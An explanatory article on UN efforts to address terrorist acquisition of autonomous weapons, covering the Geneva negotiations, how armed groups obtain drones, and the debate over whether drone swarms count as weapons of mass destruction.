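# Terrorism and non-state acquisition of autonomous weapons as a governance concern

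## How terrorist acquisition entered the UN talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. United Nations documents call it a "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. Governments have been discussing these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, mostly focusing on whether military commanders can use them lawfully and who is responsible when they kill the wrong people. A smaller part of the discussion concerns the risk that terrorists or other non-state armed groups (organised armed groups that are not part of a state's forces) might steal, buy or build such weapons. In 2019 governments agreed that whoever develops or acquires autonomous weapons should consider that risk. They have since spent three years drafting elements of a possible international instrument, and the concern has become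 less prominent in the drafts.

### What counts as autonomous

The human operator of a remotely piloted drone chooses the target and strikes it. If the operator no longer makes that choice, the same aircraft can become an autonomous weapon, though a person may still launch it and decide what kind of thing it should attack. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts that conducts the Geneva talks, a system counts as autonomous even if an operator has set the parameters of the target. The group's chair gave a more precise distinction in September 2026, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the session. He said that a system is autonomous if personnel name a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. He distinguished this from a case in which personnel have themselves identified a group of targets,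 such as a particular formation.

The definition that the group adopted that month depends on what a system can do. It covers one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" if the whole can find, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without a human operating it. The chair put on record that neither the system's design purpose nor its primary function matters. Earlier drafts had required "functionally integrated" components. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the new wording is looser, since engineers normally design integrated parts to work together, while other parts may simply happen to do so. Sari is concerned about military sensor networks, but the looser wording seems useful for covering armed groups' weapons, because it would be hard to argue that an improvised weapon falls outside the definition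 because its makers began with civilian goods.

### A treaty between states, run by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Each of its protocols covers one kind of weapon, and Løvold (2026) counts five so far in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The parties agreed in 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and the Group of Governmental Experts first met in 2017. Any of the convention's 128 parties can attend. The group adopts its reports by consensus, so any party can block a sentence, and diplomats often argue over single verbs.

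The CCW is part of international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought and binds both states and non-state parties to an armed conflict. But only states can join the convention, and a terrorist group may attack in a country at peace, where humanitarian law does not apply. The CCW can therefore address terrorist acquisition only through the conduct of states, such as how they guard their weapons and to whom they transfer them.

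### From principle (e) to principle (f)

In the group's second year, the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) recorded the concern in a paragraph on the dangers that delegations had raised. The paragraph first lists unlawful harm to civilians and combatants, arms races and a lower threshold for using force. A second sentence adds that delegations "also raised" proliferation (the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to more states or groups), acquisition and use by terrorists, and vulnerability to hacking. Principle (e) of the report's ten "possible guiding principles" covers these secondary concerns.

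In 2019 the group inserted a new principle (c), on human-machine interaction, so (e) became (f), with its wording unchanged. Delegations also discussed non-state acquisition again that year. The United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) mentions "unconstrained proliferation, including non-State actors" among the possible consequences for security. It also notes that the underlying technology has both civilian and military uses, and that the group should take care not to hinder the civilian ones. The parties to the convention adopted all eleven principles that November.

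Principle (f) is a single sentence. It applies "when developing or acquiring new weapons systems" in this area, and it names four things that "should be considered":

- physical security;
- non-physical safeguards, including cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing (feeding a system false data);
- "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups";
- the risk of proliferation.

The principle does not specify who must consider the risk of theft. Governments wrote it for governments, so the natural reading is that states must. But private companies also develop weapons, and the wording leaves open whether a state should make its contractors consider the risk or only consider it itself.

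The principle also applies only while a state is developing or acquiring a weapon. The state may later export the weapon, store it for twenty years, hand it to an allied militia or lose it in a retreat. A careful developer would consider these possibilities in advance, and "acquiring" covers the buyer in every sale, but a government selling old stock is neither developing nor acquiring a weapon. Two other principles in the same list cover later stages. Principle (b) extends human responsibility across the weapon's entire life cycle, and principle (g) carries risk assessment through to deployment.

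Principle (f) of the 2019 list is worded more weakly than principle (e), which restates an existing treaty duty and under which a "determination must be made" whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Under (f), a government need only consider the risk of terrorist acquisition. It can judge the risk to be serious and still go ahead, without recording its reasoning, telling anyone the result, paying for better guards or turning away a customer. The principle sets no level of risk at which a government ought to stop. The whole list is also "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

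The most pointed criticism came at once, in *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), which Richard Moyes wrote for Article 36, a British non-profit that works for public scrutiny of weapons. Moyes found little of use in principle (f), partly because it would fit any weapon. He argued that states ought to control access to all their arms, and that the references to hacking and spoofing only add some high-tech detail. This criticism is fair, because the drafters did not explain what autonomy changes about theft or resale. Without that explanation, a defence ministry has no particular reason to guard these weapons differently from its others.

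Moyes objects more strongly to the words "terrorist groups", and calls their inclusion in a CCW document "a retrograde step". All parties to a conflict, including armies, can commit crimes of terror, and in Moyes's view a political label does not belong in a legal framework. Only some non-state armed groups are designated as terrorist, and governments disagree about which ones should be. A state can therefore arm a militia it considers respectable without, by its own definition, ignoring the risk of terrorist acquisition. Only the vaguer reference to proliferation would cover such a transfer.

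The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, warned in August 2026 that "states and non-state armed groups" might acquire, modify or misuse such weapons. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) then refers separately to their use "for criminal or terrorist purposes". This wording is better because "terrorist" describes what someone does with the weapon, so governments do not have to agree on a list of terrorist groups.

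### The clause on making and transferring

In 2023 the parties gave the expert group the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or something weaker. The group was to build on its earlier recommendations and conclusions, including the guiding principles. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, built the work around a "rolling text", a synthesis of states' proposals that he introduced in 2024 and kept revising.

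The draft of 18 December 2025 omitted principle (f) and did not mention terrorists, proliferation or hacking. It did include section III.4, under which states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. States could keep or transfer the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them when that need ended.

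III.4 would have partly limited terrorist acquisition. It would have barred governments from making inherently indiscriminate weapons or transferring them to anyone, and a group that means to kill civilians may be content with such a weapon. But the ban depended on the weapon, regardless of who received it. If a disciplined army could use a system lawfully, nothing in the clause would have stopped a state from giving that system to a militia or leaving it in a badly guarded depot.

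Two other provisions were indirectly relevant to terrorist acquisition. Section V.4 required states to take "all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations of international law relating to these weapons by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction. That could cover an armed group preparing an attack on a state's soil, although the duty applied to violations, not mere possession of a weapon. Section III.7 recommended that states ensure they could deactivate their weapons in good time, or fit them with mechanisms for self-destruction or self-deactivation. The provision concerned control over the weapon's use, but a weapon that switches itself off is also less useful to anyone who captures it.

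### What happened in September 2026

The chair circulated a draft final report on 7 July 2026, with the elements now in numbered paragraphs. The ICRC wanted states to keep the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34. According to its working paper, paragraph 32 covers weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. That prohibition was section III.2 in the December draft, so section III.4 would now be paragraph 34.

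On 3 September, with a day and a half of meetings left, In den Bosch told delegations that he had removed "the former para 34". Austria's delegate said the paragraph had "contained manufacturing and other issues", according to the session's automatic transcript (United Nations, 2026). Its subject and number suggest that it was the clause on making, acquiring and transferring weapons.

The chair took the paragraph out because he could use neither "shall" nor "should". Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He acknowledged that the paragraph might become part of future negotiations. He did not mention any delegation defending the transfer of unlawful weapons.

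Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but were still willing to work with the text. Brazil expected later work to settle the matter. Armenia raised a different complaint, which was more important to the question of armed groups. Its delegate wanted the text to address the responsible transfer of military technology and the "possible diversion" of autonomous systems. Diversion occurs when a lawfully made or transferred weapon reaches an unauthorised user, for instance through theft, capture or resale. Keeping Section III.4 would not have resolved this concern, because a lawful weapon can still be diverted.

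The group adopted its report on 4 September. The chair had proposed to stop the clock, and Human Rights Watch dates the adoption to the early hours of the 5th. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Two of the changes it lists are relevant to terrorism. The text lost its references to design and development, and development is one of the two stages at which states had agreed in 2019 to consider theft and proliferation. The text also narrowed its legal scope from international law in general to humanitarian law, which does not govern an attack on a city at peace.

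In den Bosch presented the result a week later to the states preparing the CCW's next review conference. He listed a definition, the application of humanitarian law, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life cycle, and responsibility. His list did not include transfer or diversion. Türkiye had joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity.

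### The November conference

The chair had left the deleted paragraph to future negotiations. The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva in November 2026, was to decide whether those negotiations would take place. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

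Løvold describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and nobody seemed to know exactly what that was. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone.

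The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do this. According to the legal news service Jurist, states put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is done. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward". In Løvold's view, the process still lets Russia and the United States each veto binding rules.

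A delegation could still reintroduce the transfer clause or raise Armenia's point about diversion under this mandate. It would face the same obstacle the chair faced in September. As long as nobody knows whether the instrument will be binding, some governments will find "shall" too strong and others will find "should" too weak.

### The General Assembly

States have a second forum in the UN General Assembly in New York, where they can vote and no single government can block a resolution. Under resolution 79/62, they held informal consultations on autonomous weapons there, beginning on 12 May 2025. In a speech published by the Government of the Netherlands, In den Bosch briefed them on the Geneva work and reminded them that his group was to finish preferably before the end of 2025. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous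 Weapons Systems* (2025) included a session on security considerations alongside the legal, humanitarian, technological and ethical ones. The session's title is weak evidence of how much attention armed groups received, but the session gave any state worried about them an obvious place to raise the matter.

Since 2023, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, policymakers have also paid increasing attention to military AI in general, in the Assembly, in the Security Council and at a separate series of summits. Under this wider subject, a state can raise terrorist acquisition in New York without first showing that it belongs to the law of war. But Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so they cannot oblige a government to secure an arsenal or refuse a sale.

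## How a non-state group could obtain an autonomous weapon

An armed group could get an autonomous weapon from a state sponsor, take one from a poorly guarded state stockpile, or build one from civilian drones and software. Groups have acquired drones in all three ways, but almost all the evidence concerns drones that a person aims.

Some of these drones use automated navigation or terminal guidance, in which software flies the drone to a set location or keeps it on course if the operator loses contact. A person has still chosen the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon.

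### Supply by a sponsoring state

A group with a state sponsor needs only a way to bring the weapons in, some training and spare parts, because the sponsor has already developed and tested them. The usual obstacle is the sponsor's caution. A state that hands over an advanced weapon risks retaliation for whatever the group does with it, and cannot be sure the group will not sell the weapon, lose it or turn it on the sponsor. A cautious sponsor can supply simpler models and keep the best ones.

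Iran is the clearest example of a state sponsor. According to *Moving Targets*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Iran has supplied drone hardware to client groups, and Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis all have access to its technology. The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, used long-range drones to strike Saudi airports and oil facilities in 2022. Such drones generally navigate by satellite to a location a person chose before launch, so they are automated but not autonomous.

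A sponsor can be careful about which group it arms, but that group can then pass the weapons on. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) covers the second half of 2025 and draws on information from governments. The team, which monitors sanctions on Al-Qaida and ISIL (Islamic State), names the Houthis as one source of weapons for Al-Qaida's branch in Yemen. It also reports that Al-Shabaab, an Al-Qaida affiliate in Somalia, dealt with the Houthis to get weapons and expertise, and that Afghanistan's Taliban authorities provided most of the Pakistani Taliban's advanced equipment, including "drone attack systems". The team does not describe any of this equipment as choosing its own targets.

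### Diversion from a state's stocks

To divert an autonomous weapon from an army, a group needs access to a depot, a corrupt official or an abandoned battlefield. Guards and inventory checks make the weapon hard to take, and access codes, missing spares and lack of training make it hard to use and maintain. Autonomous weapons are also still scarce, so there are few to divert.

Plenty of evidence shows that armed groups obtain ordinary weapons from military stocks. The UN Security Council's monitors report that ISIL seized missiles, drones and military vehicles in Syria that had belonged to the former government. Several governments told the monitors that stockpiles left in Afghanistan by foreign forces had made Pakistani Taliban attacks more lethal. ISIL's West African branch, ISWAP, raided Nigerian and Cameroonian military outposts. None of the monitors' examples involves an autonomous weapon.

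Autonomy can raise or lower the risk of diversion. A group needs a pilot to use a captured piloted drone, but may only need someone to launch a weapon that finds its own targets. But a manufacturer can program such a weapon to require authorisation before it will work. Richard Moyes complained that the 2019 guiding principle on terrorist acquisition would apply to any weapon.

A group could also obtain the software without the weapon. *A Plague of Locusts?* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) lists cyberattack as a means of acquisition alongside theft, state sponsorship and a group's own development. Copying a program leaves the original in place, so the army may not know that a group has it.

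### Adapting civilian drones and software

A group that builds its own weapon needs drones, explosives, people who can make software recognise targets, and somewhere to test the result. Drones are the easiest of these to get. *Moving Targets* says munitions are usually the hardest part of an operation, because skilled bomb-makers are scarce. Testing is also difficult for a clandestine cell, since repeated trials cost money and attract attention.

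Groups have often adapted civilian drones. According to the UN Security Council's monitors, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) bought drone parts through open commercial channels and assembled them, and was expecting 25 more drones from parties in Sudan in September 2025. Al-Qaida's Yemeni branch was trying to make its commercial drones, whose range governments put at 5 to 10 kilometres, fly further and carry more. The monitors also found groups sharing what they had learned across war zones. These efforts concerned aircraft and their loads, and there was no sign of work on target selection.

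The war in Ukraine has made it easier to imagine a non-state group attempting autonomous target selection. More small drones there can now lock on to a target that the operator has designated, which adds a few hundred dollars to the price, and *Moving Targets* reports that some manufacturers produce systems that select and engage targets without human intervention. Those manufacturers serve an army at war and get constant feedback from the front. A terrorist cell has nothing comparable, but others have already attempted target selection on cheap equipment.

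### Many drones, few pilots

In a journal article, Zachary Kallenborn, Gary Ackerman and Philipp Bleek, three American researchers on terrorism and unconventional weapons, assessed the threat of a group using many drones at once. They based the assessment, which they call preliminary, on groups' motivations and capabilities. They reviewed research on terrorist innovation, suicide bombing, airpower and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but did not analyze attacks statistically.

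*Swarming Terror* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) cites two cases of drone use. An American general said that up to twelve ISIL drones were overhead at one point in 2016, during the battle for Mosul. In 2019, drones struck the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais and stopped over half of the country's daily oil output.

One essay argues that acquiring many drones is relatively easy, since anyone can order fifty online, but flying them is much harder. It cites an estimate by Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell that a pilot's performance drops sharply with more than about four drones, so fifty drones would need thirteen pilots. A large organisation could train that many but would still struggle to coordinate them. Most terrorist cells have only a handful of members and would find it nearly impossible.

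Software that lets drones share information and avoid each other could replace most of the pilots and turn the drones into a true swarm. States have demonstrated large swarms. Kallenborn and his co-authors think building a swarm takes skills well beyond those needed for ordinary drones, and they expect terrorists to weigh the effort against simpler ways of delivering more explosive. An affordable commercial drone carries a few pounds at most.

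Kallenborn and colleagues consider jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants the most likely users of several drones at once. They point to ISIL, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all of which had already used individual drones. That experience is a reasonable guide, but three of the four groups also have access to Iranian technology, so the forecast depends partly on what Iran will supply.

The Strategist's *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* argues that past attacks generally involved a single drone because secretive, compartmentalised networks are bad at coordinating pilots, and that autonomy removes this limit. But it does so only for a group with working software, which Kallenborn and his colleagues stress is difficult to obtain. This obstacle will probably shrink once working programs circulate, because a group can copy a program with almost no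 effort, whereas it has to train each pilot separately.

### What the UN found in 2021

*Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), by the UN crime research institute UNICRI and the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT), covers terrorist uses of AI more generally. Its evidence ends in early 2021, though some news stories in 2025 treated the report as new. UNICRI and UNCCT relied mainly on desk research and open sources, then held an online meeting with 27 experts in February 2021. Of these experts, 44% thought malicious use of AI for terrorist purposes was "very likely" and the other 56% thought it "somewhat likely".

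The experts also rated three fictional scenarios on a scale from 0 to 5. A drone swarm that kills an activist scored lowest, at 2.8, behind a cyberattack on vaccine supplies at 3.1 and a bombing helped by forged passports at 3.8. The scores mean little on their own because they are impressions of invented stories, but the experts evidently found an attack that relies on better forgery more plausible than one that uses a new kind of weapon.

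UNICRI and UNCCT found no clear evidence of terrorists actually using AI. They described terrorist use of drones as rare, unsophisticated and heavily dependent on human control, and found limited evidence that any non-state group had used or even sought AI-enabled drones. For self-driving vehicles, they cited a 2016 ISIL video, in which the car was actually remote-controlled, and the 2018 British prosecution of two ISIL supporters accused of planning to use a driverless car. They expected collision-avoidance features to thwart many such plans. They thought autonomous drones might arrive sooner than driverless cars because drone programmers have fewer variables to deal with.

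The paper's short passage on autonomous weapons raises the concern that groups could seize them or buy them illegally. It mentions that experts cite this risk in arguing for a ban, but it gives no example of a group obtaining a weapon in either way.

The report by UNICRI and UNCCT uses terms loosely. It classes drones as an "AI-related technology" even when a person flies them, and it calls the 2019 attack in Saudi Arabia a swarm of as many as 25 drones. That many drones can arrive together without collaborating if someone has given each one a destination. Readers who take these labels literally will think AI has been used far more than the evidence supports.

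UNICRI and UNCCT recommended further monitoring of terrorists' adoption of AI, a review of the legal questions, closer contact between officials and AI researchers, and guidelines for responding to AI-enabled attacks. They also suggested exploring certification to secure AI systems against misuse, and warned against "over-hyping" the threat. They made no recommendations on guarding military stocks, controlling weapons transfers or regulating drone sales. Their companion report from the same year, on countering terrorism online, covers defensive uses of AI by law enforcement and counter-terrorism agencies.

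### The record to 2026

Drone attacks by non-state actors are no longer rare in absolute terms. *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use*, another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, cites a study by Håvard Haugstvedt that used open sources to record 1,122 incidents of armed drone use by non-state actors. The figure covers armed drones in general, so it doesn't show how many were autonomous.

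Drones remain a small part of what most groups do. The UN Security Council's monitors counted seven drone attacks by ISWAP between January and October 2025, up from one in 2024. The seven made up under 2% of the more than 500 attacks the group carried out in those ten months.

The groups continued to invest in drones in 2026. Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) summarises the monitors' next report, which runs to June 2026, with a focus on Chinese security interests. According to this summary, the Pakistani Taliban had created a "TTP Air Force", and ISIL's Afghan branch had kept its drones. It also reports that the Turkistan Islamic Party, a Uyghur militant group, was putting money into drones, though one government judged that the group could not make advanced ones. A less reliable source, aerospace.sg's *May 2026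 global incident summary* (2026), lists strikes with one-way attack drones by rebels in Myanmar and by Hezbollah. Outside war zones, Paterson and Khalil's *The ungoverned sky* (2026), a study for Australia's Lowy Institute, found a sharp rise over five years in domestic extremist plots involving drones.

The UN Security Council's monitors found that terrorist groups used AI primarily for propaganda, and that this was not a "step change in capability". Public warnings often mention AI and drones together, which can give the impression that these groups have AI-guided drones. Speakers in the Security Council mentioned both early in the year (United Nations, 2026), as did the Council in a September statement quoted in *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* (Prokerala, 2026) and a Semafor article, *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry,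 2026).

The record therefore consists mostly of piloted attacks, plus long-range strikes with automated navigation by groups close to Iran. None of these sources documents a non-state group using a weapon that selected its own target. The best-known possible case of a weapon doing so is from Libya in 2020. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces on the side of the recognised government had used weapons able to attack without a data link to an operator, but its wording left it unclear whether any of the weapons had chosen a target alone. The forces were also fighting for a government, although one that depended heavily on militias.

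### How far to trust attribution

It is often hard to establish who launched an attack. The most damaging drone attack attributed to a non-state group is the 2019 strike on Saudi Arabia. The Houthis claimed it, and UNICRI and UNCCT list it among attacks by non-state actors, but Kallenborn and colleagues note that later evidence pointed to Iran.

Claims about suppliers are also open to dispute. In September 2025 Al-Qaida's Yemeni branch publicly denied cooperating with the Houthis, but the monitors stood by the evidence that governments had given them. Those governments may have their own reasons for blaming a rival, and the monitors warn that reliable data are hard to obtain. Their findings are more convincing when they fit a pattern across several countries, such as groups buying civilian parts, than when they rest on a single reported delivery.

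Establishing whether a person or a program chose the target is harder still. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can look the same to a witness or on video, so investigators would probably need the recovered software or a flight record. Without that evidence, a group's boasts and a manufacturer's advertisements deserve little weight. UNICRI and UNCCT cite a related warning from the researcher Renske van der Veer that consultants and companies may profit from alarm about threats they sell services against. Because the two kinds of drone are hard to tell apart, an autonomous attack could already have taken place without anyone recognising it.

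### Whether groups would want autonomy

Terrorists may adopt autonomous weapons early because they can accept much less capable ones than armies can. An army bound by humanitarian law needs a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, which is among the hardest tasks for software. A group that intends to kill civilians does not need that capability. UNICRI and UNCCT observe that such groups are unlikely to dwell on rights and freedoms, and that even a failed attack can spread fear.

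The argument is right about the legal threshold, but it does not account for why a group would want the software. An attacker who does not care who dies can send a drone to a crowded place without a program that selects people. Target selection is more useful to attackers who want to kill particular people and few others, a possibility that Kallenborn and his colleagues take seriously. Those attackers need an accurate system, so they lose the advantage of low standards.

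Not all armed groups are indifferent to civilian deaths, and a group that wants to govern people has some reason to avoid a weapon that kills its supporters at random. JNIM, the Al-Qaida affiliate expanding across Mali and its neighbours, has adjusted its propaganda to appeal to local people, according to the UN Security Council's monitors. It also massacres villagers it suspects of helping the government, so it hardly shares an army's legal constraints.

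The opposing argument is that guns and explosives already serve terrorists well. UNICRI and UNCCT cite the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman's point that groups have relied on these weapons for more than a century because they are effective and dependable. The two UN bodies also cite Audrey Kurth Cronin's list of what non-state actors look for in a new weapon, including low cost, simplicity and ease of concealment, and conclude that AI does not necessarily meet these criteria. Cronin also lists symbolic power and suitability for unexpected uses, and AI fits those criteria better.

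Some of the support for this scepticism is weak. UNICRI and UNCCT quote an estimate that 87% of data science projects never reach production, but that figure concerns organisations deciding what is worth deploying. A terrorist group may need only one system that works a few times. Their judgement that groups lacked the technical skill also predates AI that can write usable software for people who cannot program. They did note that ISIL went from first interest in drones to successful use in less than a year.

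Autonomy has practical benefits even for a group that does not care whom it kills. According to *Moving Targets*, it would reduce the need for skilled pilots and could allow attackers to be far away during the attack. Automated navigation and terminal guidance already provide much of this benefit while a person still picks the target, and they are cheaper and easier to get right. A group that is short of pilots, or whose enemy jams its drones, would therefore probably turn to them first. Independent target selection becomes more useful when targets move and no operator can stay in contact with the weapon, conditions that are more typical of a war against an army than of most terrorist attacks. The most likely early users are therefore large groups that already fight armies, especially those with a state behind them.

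## Whether armed drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

The harm an armed group could do with autonomous weapons depends largely on how many it can use at once. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, argued that governments should treat some swarms as weapons of mass destruction (WMD). That category is contested, but it traditionally covers nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons. He wrote the study for the US Air Force Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, and much of it concerns weapons that states might build. The argument is weaker for terrorists, who would struggle to field enough drones.

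### Kallenborn's argument

Kallenborn's argument that drone swarms are WMDs covers only the "armed, fully autonomous drone swarm", or AFADS. The drones in a swarm communicate and adjust to one another to pursue a shared objective. They are fully autonomous if they move and choose targets by themselves. This definition excludes a swarm whose operator approves each strike and a fixed gun turret that picks its own targets.

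Kallenborn uses the term "drones en masse" for drones that people coordinate or whose flights are programmed beforehand. Commercial equipment was already enough to fly drones this way in 2020, but he found no commercial software for a true swarm.

Kallenborn then gives three reasons why governments treat WMD differently from other weapons: WMD can cause mass casualties, they kill civilians indiscriminately, and they do harm by unusual means such as disease or radioactivity. In his view, the first two reasons apply to AFADS but the third does not, since a bomb works the same way whatever carries it.

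He argues that a swarm can grow large enough to pass any casualty threshold, and gives the example of 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles. He sees the software needed to coordinate so many drones as the main limit. An AFADS with only one lightly armed drone would not cause mass destruction, so he proposes a "swarm score", based on the number of armed drones and their munitions, to help governments decide which swarms count as weapons of mass destruction.

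His premise about civilians is that software cannot reliably tell them from military targets. It would have to distinguish a rake from a rifle in rain or shadow, and recognise that the person with the rifle may be a farmer, or a soldier too badly wounded to fight. The two premises are connected. People cannot closely control a very large swarm, so an attacker who wants more drones has a reason to let software choose the targets.

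### Comparison with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Kallenborn rates swarms as less lethal than traditional WMD. The abstract of START's later talk *Swarms of Mass Destruction* compares them to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly low-yield nuclear weapons. A swarm would act faster than a disease, and weather would generally affect it less than it would affect a chemical or biological agent, although even modest winds can hinder small drones. But defenders have many more ways to stop a swarm. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, though he accepts that civilians are unlikely to have any.

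He considers four traditional roles of WMD. Swarms would be highly effective at causing mass casualties among infantry or civilians without air defences, and he fears that some states might use them for genocide. They would be a poor strategic deterrent, because deterrents must be reliable and defenders could stop many of the drones. Attackers could also use swarms for assassination or to keep an enemy out of an area, but a swarm is noisy and conspicuous, its wreckage may show who sent it, and small drones soon run out of power.

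Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, takes the opposite view on deterrence. Choussat argues that a rogue state could threaten a whole city with a swarm, which is difficult with chemical weapons, and could do so without endangering its own side, as a biological weapon might. The disagreement is mostly about defences, which Choussat expects to leave much of a city unprotected.

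Kallenborn suggests that terrorists might welcome a swarm's visibility, since they often want attention, but in 2020 he knew of no non-state group that had developed one. He expected only advanced militaries to build sophisticated swarms in the near term, though non-state groups might manage basic ones later. The closest case he found was a January 2018 attack on two Russian bases in Syria with 13 crude drones, which he classes as "drones en masse" rather than a swarm. Russia reported no injuries. A rebel group claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn could not confirm it.

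### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula can test the premise that harm scales:

expected casualties = number of drones × share that reach a target × casualties per strike

The table assumes two casualties per strike throughout. Its round numbers are invented to show how the formula behaves and do not forecast a real attack. The middle column has some basis in fact, though, because Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets.

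| Number of drones | 5% reach a target | 25% reach a target | 75% reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 casualties | 25 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Suppose that mass destruction begins at 1,000 casualties, one of the possible thresholds Kallenborn mentions in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, and that each drone that gets through causes two casualties. A state with 10,000 drones would reach that threshold even if it lost 95% of them. A small group with 50 drones would cause at most 100 casualties. With 1,000 drones, the result would depend on how many the defences stopped. Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, used 1,000 drones, each with a small explosive, as a rough baseline for mass destruction, and called for modelling to replace that figure.

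In the formula, the share of drones that get through does not depend on their number, but a large attack can exhaust a defence. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* discusses Hughes's salvo equations, a model of combat in which each side can intercept only so many incoming missiles. By the same logic, a defence able to stop 200 drones would stop all of the small group's 50 but only 2% of the state's 10,000. Terrorists can narrow the gap by choosing a place with no defences, and it also narrows because some of a large swarm's strikes would hit the same targets.

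The calculation supports Kallenborn's premise if an attacker can supply the drones, but it does not show that any attacker can, and some of his evidence for that is weak. In the Modern War Institute article, he illustrates how easily drone numbers can grow by citing Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But he acknowledges in a note to his study that the thousand drones at the 2018 Olympics followed a preprogrammed routine and did not communicate, so a large display is not necessarily a swarm.

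An attack that caused seventy-five casualties would fall far below the threshold, but it would still be a major terrorist attack, whatever the legal category of the weapon.

### Other weapons also scale

Kallenborn acknowledges, citing the defence analyst Al Mauroni, that a definition based only on effects would cover large explosives and even the airliners of 11 September 2001. In the Modern War Institute article, he responds that various factors limit the size and impact of conventional weapons, while few limit a swarm. This is not convincing as it stands, since armies have long increased the harm from bombs and artillery by using more of them.

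Early experience in Ukraine favoured the objection. According to Small Wars Journal's *Drones Are Not Artillery Yet*, massed artillery was causing 80% of the war's casualties, while a drone raid on a Russian arsenal reportedly killed nobody and injured 13 people. By July 2026, Choussat attributed 80% of casualties to drones. Drones are clearly no longer a minor weapon, but these casualties come from many separate strikes over a long war, much as artillery casualties did.

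Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, says they become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want" (quoted in Weber, 2023, *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*). Unlike guns, which need more crews as their number grows, an autonomous swarm could grow without a matching increase in operators. A terrorist cell could therefore mount a large attack with few pilots, but it would still have to buy, store, arm and launch the drones.

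In a July 2026 exchange on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, one commenter answered the objection that trucks are deadlier than drones by arguing that drones can threaten many more people for the weight they carry, which makes them useful as a deterrent. The commenter conceded, though, that terrorists might find such weapons harder to acquire and use than a truck.

### Whether a swarm must be indiscriminate

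A weapon's danger to civilians depends on its design and on where people use it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines may eventually distinguish civilians better than soldiers do, because they can hold their fire even when that puts them at risk, combine more information, and act without fear or anger. Kallenborn replies that freedom from emotion helps only once a machine has near-human judgement, and that commanders will not want to lose valuable equipment. But he accepts that future technology may ease the problem.

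He also accepts that circumstances matter. Warships are easier to recognise than fighters in a village, and South Korea can place a self-targeting turret in the demilitarised zone because few civilians go there. But a weapon that moves by itself may follow a target out of such an area or leave by mistake. Drones in a swarm also communicate, so one that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one can pass the error to the rest.

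These are good reasons for caution, but they do not support Kallenborn's occasional description of AFADS as inherently indiscriminate. His study limits the claim to the near term. Unlike a nuclear weapon's blast, a swarm could become more selective with better software. If the software became good enough, the swarm would no longer be a WMD by his moral test, even though it would be just as destructive.

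The premise is also less relevant to terrorists than to states, since more accurate recognition would not protect civilians from a group that means to kill them.

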